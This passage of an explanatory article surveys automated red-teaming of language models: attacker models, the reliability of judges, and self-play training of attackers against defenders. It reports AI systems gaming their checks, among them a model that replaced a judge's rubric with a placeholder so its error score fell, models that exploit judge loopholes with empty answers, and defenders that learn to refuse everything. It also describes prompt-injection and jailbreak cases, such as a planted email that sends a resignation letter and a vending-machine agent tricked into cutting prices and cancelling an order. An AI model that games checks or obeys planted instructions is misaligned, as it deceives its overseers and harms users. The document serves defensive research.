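He and colleagues examined the other two collections with the same kind of dictionary and found that both soon stopped adding new techniques. RL-Hammer's techniques explained about 0.20 of a set of unseen attacks on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 0.60 for PIPETTE's. However, nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and PIPETTE's attacker trained on that model's grades. The hijacked tasks are better evidence, and PIPETTE's collection did best on them in all four setups. But it was also the largest collection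 on both models, and the three attackers sampled their attacks differently, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

The full PIPETTE system also trains the target to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 tasks against any of three models, and Qwen3-4B did its ordinary work about as well as before. Those attackers relied on a small model, and a stronger one might do better. He et al. also attacked and retrained only once, so they could not find weaknesses that retraining introduced. Repeating the cycle could reveal them, as could self-play.

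### When an agent runs the whole assessment

Other tools automate the work around the attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that takes goals in plain language, chooses attacks from existing toolkits, runs them, scores the results and writes up the findings. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals and had a reported success rate of 85 per cent, though the article does not specify whether that is the percentage of attacks or of goals.

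The speed is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, and a full assessment with every type of attack would take days. Kimi 2.5 both wrote and judged the attacks, so its blind spots as an attacker may also have affected the scores. Dreadnode chose Kimi because more cautious models sometimes refused to build the attacks. Such refusals leave gaps in the most sensitive subjects, where developers most need results. Dreadnode has not formally compared the agent with human experts. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its developers, says skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning and at attacks with little precedent.

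The agent's operators also had to decide whom to tell about its findings, and when. Dreadnode published some of Llama Scout's harmful answers word for word, including chemical synthesis steps, and Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta beforehand. He described the work as a research demonstration meant to raise awareness. Gautam and colleagues were more careful and shared their findings on the best-protected models with the providers before publication.

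A company that attacks only its own products will also face this decision, because attacks often work on models they were not built for. Wen and colleagues trained one attacker against GPT-4o and a Llama model, and it succeeded in 56 per cent of test cases against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the cycle for the email assistant finds a planted email that also works on a competitor's assistant, someone has to warn the competitor and will need a contact and a deadline. Before the first attack, the developer should settle both and bar the agent from publishing anything itself.

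### Choosing which attacks to repair

After a few hours, the attacker model may have produced a thousand emails that succeed as attacks. If a repair agent receives them all, most of its examples will use the same technique, so the developer should first group the emails by technique. A model can group them using explanations like PIPETTE's, if a person reads a sample from each group to check that the emails belong together.

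The next step is to remove duplicates within each group, but comparing texts is not enough. When Gautam and colleagues put together their sets of 200, they removed repeated texts and required a minimum number of prompts for each kind of harm, but neither step limits how often one technique appears. It is better to keep a few emails per technique that differ in what they ask for, where they place the instruction and what the user was doing at the time. The developer should remove duplicates before setting aside the held-out attacks. Otherwise the repair agent may study one copy of an email while the test uses another.

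Finally, the developer ranks the groups by harm. The number of emails in a group mostly reflects the attacker's habits, so it makes a poor guide. A simple alternative is to multiply the share of reruns in which the technique works by a weight for the damage it does. With invented figures for the email assistant:

| Technique | Working emails | Works on rerun | Worst result | Harm, 1 to 10 | Priority |
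|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the task is finished | 900 | 40% | An advertisement in a summary | 1 | 0.4 |
| Poses as an item on the user's to-do list | 80 | 30% | A private document goes to a stranger | 8 | 2.4 |
| Hides in a quoted earlier message | 20 | 10% | The letter of resignation goes out | 9 | 0.9 |

The technique behind 90 per cent of the emails comes last. People should set the harm weights, because the weights depend on what the product's users could lose, and they should set them before seeing which techniques are easy to fix. They should also look more closely at a rare technique with a high weight before patching it, because with only 20 emails in the group, a few mistakes by the judge could account for much of its apparent success.

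## Judging whether an attack worked

Ranking techniques by harm only makes sense if the attacks in each group worked. Developers use four main kinds of judge to determine whether they did.

| Judge | Works well for | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the final state | Attacks that must cause an action, such as sending a letter | Misses harm outside the records it checks, such as a false summary |
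| Classifier | Large numbers of jailbreaks aimed at familiar kinds of harmful text | Flags harmless replies on alarming subjects |
| Model with a rubric (written criteria) | Goals particular to one product, such as a summary that misleads the user | Gives different verdicts when the tone of the reply or the wording of the rubric changes |
| Person | Rare, serious or ambiguous cases, and checks on the other judges | Works slowly and can also misread a reply |

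The planted email needs two of these. A rule can confirm from the log that a message went to the chief executive, but a model or a person has to decide whether the message amounts to a resignation. If the log shows that no message was sent, the model's judgment shouldn't count. After months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts, Wahi (2026) recommends in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a mechanical rejection stand even when a model approves.

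Mechanical checks can fail too. In one of Wahi's prototypes, a model that was meant to improve the rubric of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 each time. Those 3s were closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. A check that can't read its input should therefore report an error instead of giving a verdict.

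Rubrics are convenient because a model can write one for each goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker model trained on rubric-based verdicts. In one version, the target model applied the rubric. This is risky because the weakness that allowed an attack to succeed may also affect the verdict.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the attacker model makes 10,000 attempts and 1 per cent of them truly succeed. The judge catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures.

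| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack worked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Attack failed | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged attempts (31 per cent) are real successes, because failures outnumber successes by 99 to 1. The judge still classifies 97.9 per cent of all attempts correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent correctly, so overall agreement is a poor measure when successes are rare.

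A second judge could check the 288 flagged cases. If it has the same error rates as the first judge and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 81 real successes and about four false ones. Then 95 per cent of the remaining cases are real, but the two judges together miss 19 successes instead of 10. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, 99 false alarms remain and only 45 per cent of the remaining cases are real.

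A person who reads all 288 flagged attempts can remove nearly every false alarm, but won't find the 10 successes that the judge missed. Reading a random 500 of the unflagged attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of turning up at least one of these. It is easier to test the judge on past attacks that people have confirmed as successful and count how many it catches.

Human labels can also correct the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical screening, which in this case gives:

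true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)
= (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%

The correction is only as accurate as the developer's estimates of the two error rates, which come from labelled examples. With 100 labelled successes and 500 labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to about 2.3 per cent. With 5,000 labelled failures, the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent. When successes are this rare, labelling more failures helps most, because a small change in the false-flag rate changes the result so much.

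### How reliable judges are on attacks

The 31 per cent in the example is not especially pessimistic. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four models under five methods of attack. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

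Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. They would probably do better on a random sample, because the replies were hard cases that one judge had already flagged as harmful. But flagged replies are the ones that a cycle passes on for repair. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack tried up to 10,000 times per request, which gave the judge many chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one.

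A panel of judges may not help much either. One judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 per cent on replies that the other three judges all got wrong.

Judges can also miss harmful replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a classifier and three general models, which were given a rubric, on 596 replies that people had labelled. The classifier caught 97 per cent of the harmful replies, and about 84 per cent of its flags were correct. The general models caught between 6 and 65 per cent, but they were small and the rubric was untuned, so a larger model might do much better. The classifier had an advantage because its developers had collected these replies to validate it. In Schwinn and colleagues' tests, it was right only 45 per cent of the time on one set of replies.

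An ordinary test may not show which judge will stay accurate against an attacker. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues tested four classifiers on 100 labelled replies. The best classifier missed 2 per cent of the harmful replies, but it missed all of them when the researchers surrounded the same harmful text with harmless text. Another classifier's miss rate rose from 12 to 36 per cent when a model merely rewrote the replies as stories.

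### The same mistake in both rewards

In a cycle that trains on the judge's verdicts, each mistake affects both models. In the example, 198 of the 288 rewards go to attacks that failed, so the attacker model learns to produce whatever triggers the judge's false positives. The defender model loses reward for its 198 harmless replies to those attacks, and may start to refuse harmless requests on the same subjects. It also earns full reward for the 10 harmful replies that the judge missed. Both models can therefore improve their scores without getting better at attacking or at following the policy.

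Gao's results suggest that a defender trained on the verdicts of a general model acting as judge could learn to apologise first and then comply. Placing a single sentence of refusal before a harmful reply changed 39 to 88 per cent of the general models' correct verdicts. The added refusal almost never changed the classifier's verdicts, but an attack computed from the classifier's openly available weights changed 21 of 30 correct ones.

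Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first. They trained a small model on maths problems with a language model's verdicts as its only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker kept track of the correct answers. Beforehand, they had taught the model to give 14 kinds of empty answer now and then, such as a lone bracket. They could predict the first flaw it would exploit from a simple product:

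exposure = how often the model gives the empty answer × how often the judge accepts it

In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the answer with the highest exposure came first, while the answer that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from exploitation. With the same starting models, a judge that was 97.9 per cent accurate was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and one that was 93.3 per cent accurate was exploited in only one.

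Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an empty answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. An attacker model may be in the same position against a well-defended target, because nearly all its real attacks fail. The experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, since the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps unless Lyu and colleagues had taught it to give empty answers. A developer can still use the same method before training by sampling the attacker model's failed attempts, grouping them and checking which groups the judge accepts.

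### Training the judge as well

If attackers and defenders adapt to the judge, one response is to let the judge adapt too. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, all starting from the same base model. The attacker rewrites harmful requests and is penalized for repeating itself. The judge labels each reply as unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the defender earns −1, 0 or +1 respectively, so it can't get the top score by refusing everything. The judge is trained on labels that several other models choose by majority vote.

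GPT-5.2, a fixed outside model, judged attacks on a separate model, Qwen3-8B. With the largest of three base models, the share of attack prompts that worked rose from 22 to 68 per cent over 16 rounds. The share of prompts that jailbroke the defender on a standard test fell from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent over 10 rounds, and its scores on reasoning tests hardly changed.

The judge gained less, with the largest model improving from 97.0 to 98.2 per cent accuracy on 3,000 test replies and the smallest from 48.2 to 56.2 per cent. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because Tan and colleagues kept only replies on which two automatic labelling methods agreed, which would remove many of the difficult cases. They also never compared the system with one in which only the judge stayed fixed, so it isn't clear how much the judge's training contributed.

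Training the judge during the cycle removes the fixed standard for measuring progress. If the judge reports fewer successful attacks in round ten than in round one, the defender may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Comparing the judge with the voting models won't reveal which happened if those models share a blind spot, since the judge learns to copy it. Tan and colleagues warn that errors may grow over the rounds and call for outside validation. A developer who trains the judge should at least keep a frozen copy of it and a human-labelled set outside the cycle, and score every version of the defender with both.

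### Repairing the reward model before the target

Some systems use one model to find successful attacks and another, the reward model, to score replies during training. Amazon's *ARES* looks for cases in which the reward model fails as well as the target. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) have an attacker model build each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and write one harmful and one safe reply to it. The target also answers the prompt. A separate judge then rates the target's answer for harm, and the reward model scores the replies. This can reveal three kinds of failure:

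| What happens | What needs repair |
|---|---|
| The reward model gives the attacker's harmful reply a high score, but the target answers safely | Reward model |
| The target answers harmfully and the reward model gives it a low score | Target |
| The target answers harmfully and the reward model gives it a high score | Both |

The reward model has to be repaired before the target, because otherwise training would keep rewarding the target for some of the harmful answers it is supposed to unlearn. Both repairs also include ordinary examples, to preserve the target's abilities and limit false refusals.

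Before the repair, 63.5 per cent of attack attempts revealed a failure, compared with 4.3 per cent in a second round afterwards. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 75 to 95 per cent. False refusals on a separate test rose from 7 to 10 per cent. Repairing the reward model as well as the target seems to have helped. The full repair reached 91 per cent on HarmBench with 2,000 attack prompts, while repairing only the target reached 86 per cent with 3,000.

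ARES keeps its judge fixed and doesn't train the target on the judge's verdicts, so the target has less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses. But if the judge and the reward model make the same mistake, a double failure looks like a safe answer. This is a real possibility because the target, reward model and judge all derive from Qwen models. Liang and colleagues did check 100 of the judge's verdicts. Three security researchers agreed with all the safe verdicts and, on average, 96 per cent of the unsafe ones. A DeepSeek model agreed nearly as often.

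Those 100 cases came from before the repair, when failures were common. After the repair, the measured failure rate was 4.3 per cent, and a judge that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of safe answers could account for nearly half of that. Liang and colleagues think many of the remaining failures are ambiguous, which is another reason to have people label them.

### Calibrating the judge

Calibration compares the judge's verdicts with human labels. For the email assistant, the developer takes flagged and unflagged attempts from every class of attack. Two people label each attempt without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. They need a written standard. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers, for instance, counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A developer could reasonably require usable instructions instead, as long as the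 judge applies the same rule.

Labels also contain mistakes. In Gao's check of 80 replies, an opening refusal misled an annotator twice. Wahi describes software that accidentally reversed some reviewers' decisions. The optimising model then deleted correct compliance rules to match the faulty labels.

The developer should record the catch rate and the false-flag rate for each class of attack. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of failed emails that claim the task is finished, and 10 per cent of those that are disguised as an item on the to-do list. If there are eight "task finished" emails for every to-do item, the overall false-flag rate is 2 per cent. If the attacker model then switches entirely to to-do items, the rate rises to 10 per cent, although the judge hasn't changed.

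A patch can have a similar effect. In the example of 10,000 attempts, a patch might stop none of the 100 successful attacks but make the assistant's replies shorter, so that the judge wrongly flags only 1 per cent of failures. The judge would then flag 189 attempts instead of 288. If the formula still uses the old 2 per cent, it gives a true rate slightly below zero, and the useless patch appears to have stopped every attack.

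Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when comparing two models using a calibration from only one of them. On biology questions, one judge's catch rate exceeded its false-flag rate by 38 points for one model's answers and by only 9 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models made the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the true result.

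People need to label new replies whenever the attacker model finds a new technique or a patch changes how the target writes. A change to the judge takes less work, since the developer can run the new version on replies that people have already labelled. Even a reworded rubric calls for this check, because *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its prompt as well as on the model.

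Between rounds of labelling, a few impossible cases can give an early warning. Wahi includes tests that no honest system can pass, so a success points to cheating. For the email assistant, the developer could include some copies with no send function. If the judge reports that one of them sent a letter, either the judge is wrong or the test has been tampered with.

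## Training the model against its attacker

A developer with a calibrated judge can use the judge's verdicts as rewards to train the target model to resist attacks. Google DeepMind described an early version of this method for Gemini in May 2025. The results were mixed: in the passport test, retraining stopped one attack completely but barely weakened another.

Retraining a model on past attacks has a built-in delay. The attacker develops its attacks against a model that the developer is about to replace, and the new model learns to resist attacks that the next attacker may not use. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses self-play, the method behind GPT‑Red, so that the attacker and the model each train against the other's latest version.

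### The game and its two rewards

Liu and colleagues write the training game as a minimax problem:

min over π_A, max over π_D: E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

Here π_A is the attacker's policy, the probabilities with which it writes each possible attack, and π_D is the defender's policy. The attacker writes an attack, y_A, and the defender replies with y_D. The judge's reward, r, runs from −1 for an unsafe reply to 1 for a safe and useful one, with a plain refusal at 0. E is the average over many attacks and replies. The defender changes π_D to raise this average, and the attacker changes π_A to lower it. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

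In practice each side has its own reward. For the email assistant, the attacker could earn a point whenever the letter of resignation goes out. The defender could earn one point for not sending the letter and another for writing the out-of-office reply that the user asked for. The second point is essential. Suppose the assistant faces 100 tasks, each with a planted email in the inbox:

| What the assistant does | Points for resisting only | Points for resisting and finishing |
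|---|---|---|
| Refuses every task | 100 | 100 |
| Obeys 10 planted emails and finishes the other 90 tasks | 90 | 180 |
| Obeys no planted email and finishes every task | 100 | 200 |

If a model is rewarded only for resisting attacks, it can get the top score by refusing every request. A perfect assistant would score the same, but refusing everything is much easier to learn, so training will usually produce that behavior first. If the model is also rewarded for helping with legitimate requests, an assistant that refuses everything scores lower than one that helps but still makes mistakes.

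This can happen with real models. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, a method that disturbs a model's internal activations instead of writing attacks. It made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly all harmful requests, but on one test the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

A jailbreak contains no legitimate task for the defender to complete, so developers add harmless requests to the training. In Liu and colleagues' system, half of the starting requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites some of these to look suspicious and earns a reward if the defender refuses them, so it searches for false refusals as well as harmful replies.

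The attacker's reward also needs to depend on whether the attack is valid. Otherwise, an attacker model can win by, for instance, rewriting a harmful request into a different one or answering the request itself. Liu and colleagues reward the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) never let an attack win if it changes the request's meaning.

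Paulus and colleagues, who did this work at Meta, also argue against a zero-sum game. If the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Their system, AdvGame, rewards the attacker only for making the defender misjudge the request, by helping with a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. The two sides then solve separate problems, where R_A and R_D are their rewards:

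attacker: max over π_A of E[R_A]
defender: max over π_D of E[R_D]

Both sides also lose reward for drifting too far from their starting models, which keeps the attacks readable but limits what the defender learns. On HarmBench, AdvGame reduced the success rate of TAP, an attack that writes prompts in ordinary language, from 48.8 to 10.0 per cent. An attack that computes strings of characters from the model's weights still succeeded on 25.3 per cent of requests, down from 61.6 per cent.

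### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that in such an equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt. If one prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and bring the average reward down to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the two policies would not be in equilibrium.

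The result is attractive, but it depends on conditions that real training doesn't meet.

| The proof assumes | In training |
|---|---|
| Both sides have reached an equilibrium. | Training stops after a limited number of steps, about 200 in this case. Liu and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee convergence. |
| The attacker can find and send any prompt. | The attacker is a fairly small model that rewrites requests from a fixed collection. |
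| A reply is safe if the judge scores it as safe. | The judge misses some harmful replies, and the defender has no reason to stop giving them. |
| The two rewards are exact opposites. | The models also earn rewards for following a format, and the attacker for preserving the request's intent. |

The theorem also covers only safety. A model that refuses everything is safe under the theorem's definition, so usefulness depends entirely on how much the judge rewards helpful answers.

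*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from RL-Hammer's, uses a stricter condition called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender's reply to be the best available after every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. The stricter condition matters because language models choose their replies partly at random, so the argument from the Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. A few harmful replies could still occur among many good ones, whereas the stricter condition rules out every harmful reply. But the defender trains only on prompts it receives, so nothing enforces the condition for the rest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large models.

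### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model receives a request, reasons privately and rewrites the request. As the defender, it receives only the rewritten request and answers it. The WildGuard classifier labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. Training compares each role's rewards only with other rewards for the same role, which Liu and colleagues found critical when one set of weights learns from opposite goals.

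Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and most runs took only two to four hours on four graphics processors. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of rewritten harmful requests, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4 to 48.9 per cent. After training, the model answered 97.9 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99.2 per cent.

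The abstract's improvement of "up to 95%" matches a result for Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests, where the share that drew harmful replies fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. The gains were smaller against rewritten requests and against attackers that adapt. An attack planned over several messages still achieved 80 per cent of its goals against Qwen2.5-7B, down from 88.

Training on the game alone also damaged ordinary conversation. The rate at which a judge preferred Qwen2.5-14B's answers to GPT-4o's fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues raised it to 38.1 per cent by mixing in examples of the original model's answers to ordinary requests. But this also raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 27.2 to 37.2 per cent, so the developer has to decide how much protection to give up for better conversation.

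Two other groups later tested the Qwen2.5-7B version that Liu and colleagues had released. Both confirmed a large improvement on WildJailbreak. On DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts shared online, Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0 to 22.2 per cent. Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3 per cent both before and after training, and Wen and colleagues measured 32.7 per cent before and 32.3 after. Both groups were promoting rival methods, and they may have tested an earlier version of the model. Still, both found little or no improvement on DAN, which suggests that the defence may not extend far beyond the attacks it trained on.

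Another drawback of using one set of weights for both roles is that the released model has been trained to write attacks, so developers can no longer keep the attacker in a restricted store. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model capable of writing harmful attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender if a user finds the right prompt. For a similar reason, OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red separate from the models it releases.

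### Separate attackers and defenders

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system. Like MAGIC, AdvGRPO trains separate attacker and defender models in alternation, keeping one fixed while the other learns. Both systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method RL-Hammer uses to compare each draft's score with the average for its group.

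In both systems, the attacker learns to attack before the game begins. Wen and colleagues train MAGIC's attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, each example with a written explanation of how the rewrite was produced. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train their attacker alone against GPT-4.1. They found that when both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Once every attack fails, neither model has much left to learn from.

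Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried unaligned models against GPT-4.1, and these succeeded on 11.5 to 55 per cent of HarmBench requests. The best attacker they trained, which could send up to five messages and adjust to each reply, succeeded on 91 per cent. It also succeeded on 82 to 88.5 per cent with three other models, which were not used in its training.

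AdvGRPO's attacker receives one score for the effect of its attack and another for the quality of the prompt. The second score drops to zero if the attacker starts answering the harmful request, a common failure in longer exchanges. Bullwinkel and colleagues put both scores on a common scale before adding them. Otherwise, a score that varies little would have almost no influence on training.

All three systems, and AdvGame, have results for the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B:

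| System | Weights | Judge during training | WildJailbreak attacks that work | DAN attacks that work | Suspicious but harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | WildGuard | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| AdvGame | Separate | Qwen2.5-32B | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 100 → 94.4 |
| MAGIC | Separate | Qwen3Guard | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
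| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | Separate | GPT-4.1 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 88.8 |

*Per cent of prompts, before and after training, as each system's own developers measured them.*

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. The success rate for the same untrained model on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6 to 86.4 per cent, mainly because the groups used different judges and settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGRPO with AdvGame using AdvGame figures copied from Paulus and colleagues, who used another judge. WildJailbreak is also a fairly easy test for Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, because all three took their starting requests from the same collection as the test.

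Every system in the table made the model somewhat less willing to answer harmless requests. AdvGRPO did worst, with false refusals rising from 0.8 to 11.2 per cent. With a smaller attacker, false refusals rose only to 4.4 per cent, but the model was less safe, with WildJailbreak attacks succeeding 31.7 per cent of the time instead of 21.2. Each figure comes from a single training run.

MAGIC's low attack success rates may partly reflect the choice of judge. Qwen3Guard provided the training rewards and also scored most of the tests. By its scoring, harmful replies to plain HarmBench requests fell from 25.0 to 1.9 per cent. When GPT-4o judged a similar test, they fell by only about half, from 25.6 to 13.4 per cent. Exploitation of Qwen3Guard can't explain the whole gap between the judges, since Self-RedTeam, which was trained with another judge, shows a similar gap (4.7 per cent with Qwen3Guard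 and 19.4 with GPT-4o).

After MAGIC training, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its conversational ability, but the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 38.1 to 31.0 per cent. Attacks over several messages still often worked. When the attacker had ten strategies for each harmful goal, at least one succeeded on 85.4 per cent of goals, compared with 94.9 per cent before training.

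### How much the moving attacker helps

Training two models together is more complicated than training a defender against a fixed attacker, so it needs to produce better results to justify the extra work. Wen and colleagues compared full MAGIC with several simpler versions on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that work | Suspicious but harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
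| Harmful requests only, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Trained attacker that stays fixed | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Attacker that starts without special training | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Full MAGIC has the highest attack success rate of the trained versions and the lowest false refusal rate. So in this experiment, training against a changing attacker mostly helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who looked only at attack success would choose the version whose attacker had no special training, which has almost four times the false refusal rate of full MAGIC (12.4 per cent against 3.2).

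Paulus and colleagues found that training AdvGame's defender against an attacker that kept learning improved safety as well. Against this defender, 8.5 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts worked, compared with 16.6 per cent when the defender was trained against a fixed attacker. On HarmBench the difference was negligible, at 4.7 and 5.1 per cent.

Two less obvious choices made a bigger difference. AdvGame's judge compares two replies and picks the better one. When it scored each reply separately, 30.8 per cent of the WildJailbreak attacks worked. The rewards during that run had looked better than usual, as one would expect if the models were exploiting the judge. AdvGame also generates its training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights. Without this smoothing, 49.5 per cent of the attacks worked. A developer with limited time should probably get the judge and the stability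 of training right before adding a moving attacker.

The groups got different results on whether GRPO is stable enough for this kind of game. Paulus and colleagues tried it in AdvGame and saw the defender's rewards swing and then decline. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it stable, even when they repeated their training three times with each of three features removed in turn: the separate scaling of rewards, the attacker's early training and the longer turns between the two models. None of these features alone therefore explains the difference. They also trained only small sets of added weights and used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and either choice may have helped.

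The results still varied from run to run. With all features in place, WildJailbreak attacks worked 21.8 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Without the attacker's early training, the average was 32.1 per cent and the standard deviation 16.9 points. Three runs are too few to establish the difference in averages. With a spread that wide, a developer who trains only once could easily get a much weaker defender than the average suggests.

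Training an attacker against a defender that is also learning can make the attacks more varied, but does not guarantee it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. Wen and colleagues' attacker combined strategies that its examples had only shown separately, such as role-play and translation. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and two existing methods for keeping a model's output varied did not fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrowness explains their defender's weak result on DAN. One possible cause is the attacker's early training against a fixed model, which also narrowed the attacks in Liu and colleagues' tests. Rewarding new techniques directly, as PIPETTE does, might help.

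### GPT‑Red

OpenAI applied self-play on a much larger scale, training GPT‑Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training on text. GPT‑Red faced a varied group of defender models. This should make it harder for the attacker to succeed by exploiting one model's peculiarities, although OpenAI has not published a comparison with a single defender.

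The threat model differs between training environments. GPT‑Red might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It earns a reward only for a valid failure, so it has to find stronger attacks as the defenders improve.

OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 using attacks from the finished GPT‑Red, so GPT‑5.6 did not go through the full game that produced GPT‑Red.

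OpenAI tested GPT‑Red on a rebuilt version of an existing prompt-injection contest, using scenarios that differed from those in training. GPT‑Red succeeded against GPT‑5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13 per cent. OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many attempts or how much time each side had. A model that can try thousands of drafts can succeed in more scenarios than people do, even if its individual attacks are no better. That ability is still useful to a developer looking for faults.

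In another test, GPT‑Red attacked an Andon Labs AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT‑Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated version, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest allowed, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing at the time of the announcement. The test is more realistic than most because GPT‑Red did not have the full design of the system, though it had practised on a close copy.

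OpenAI also tested GPT‑Red on 10 new scenarios where it had to get a coding agent to leak private data. It succeeded in more of them than a version of GPT‑5.5 that had only received instructions to attack, and used fewer tokens. This agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that good attackers need specific training.

GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT‑Red's attacks, failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections in environments kept out of training. An early version of GPT‑Red had discovered a class of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. These attacks had success rates as high as 95 per cent or more against GPT‑5.1, but less than 10 per cent against GPT‑5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT‑5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best released model from four months earlier.

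All of these figures come from OpenAI, and the 0.05 per cent measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. Testing in new environments shows that GPT‑5.6 Sol did not merely memorise particular scenarios, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker that uses different methods. Against AdvGame's trained defender, for example, AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3 per cent of HarmBench requests, while the attack that computes strings from the model's weights succeeded on more than twice as many.

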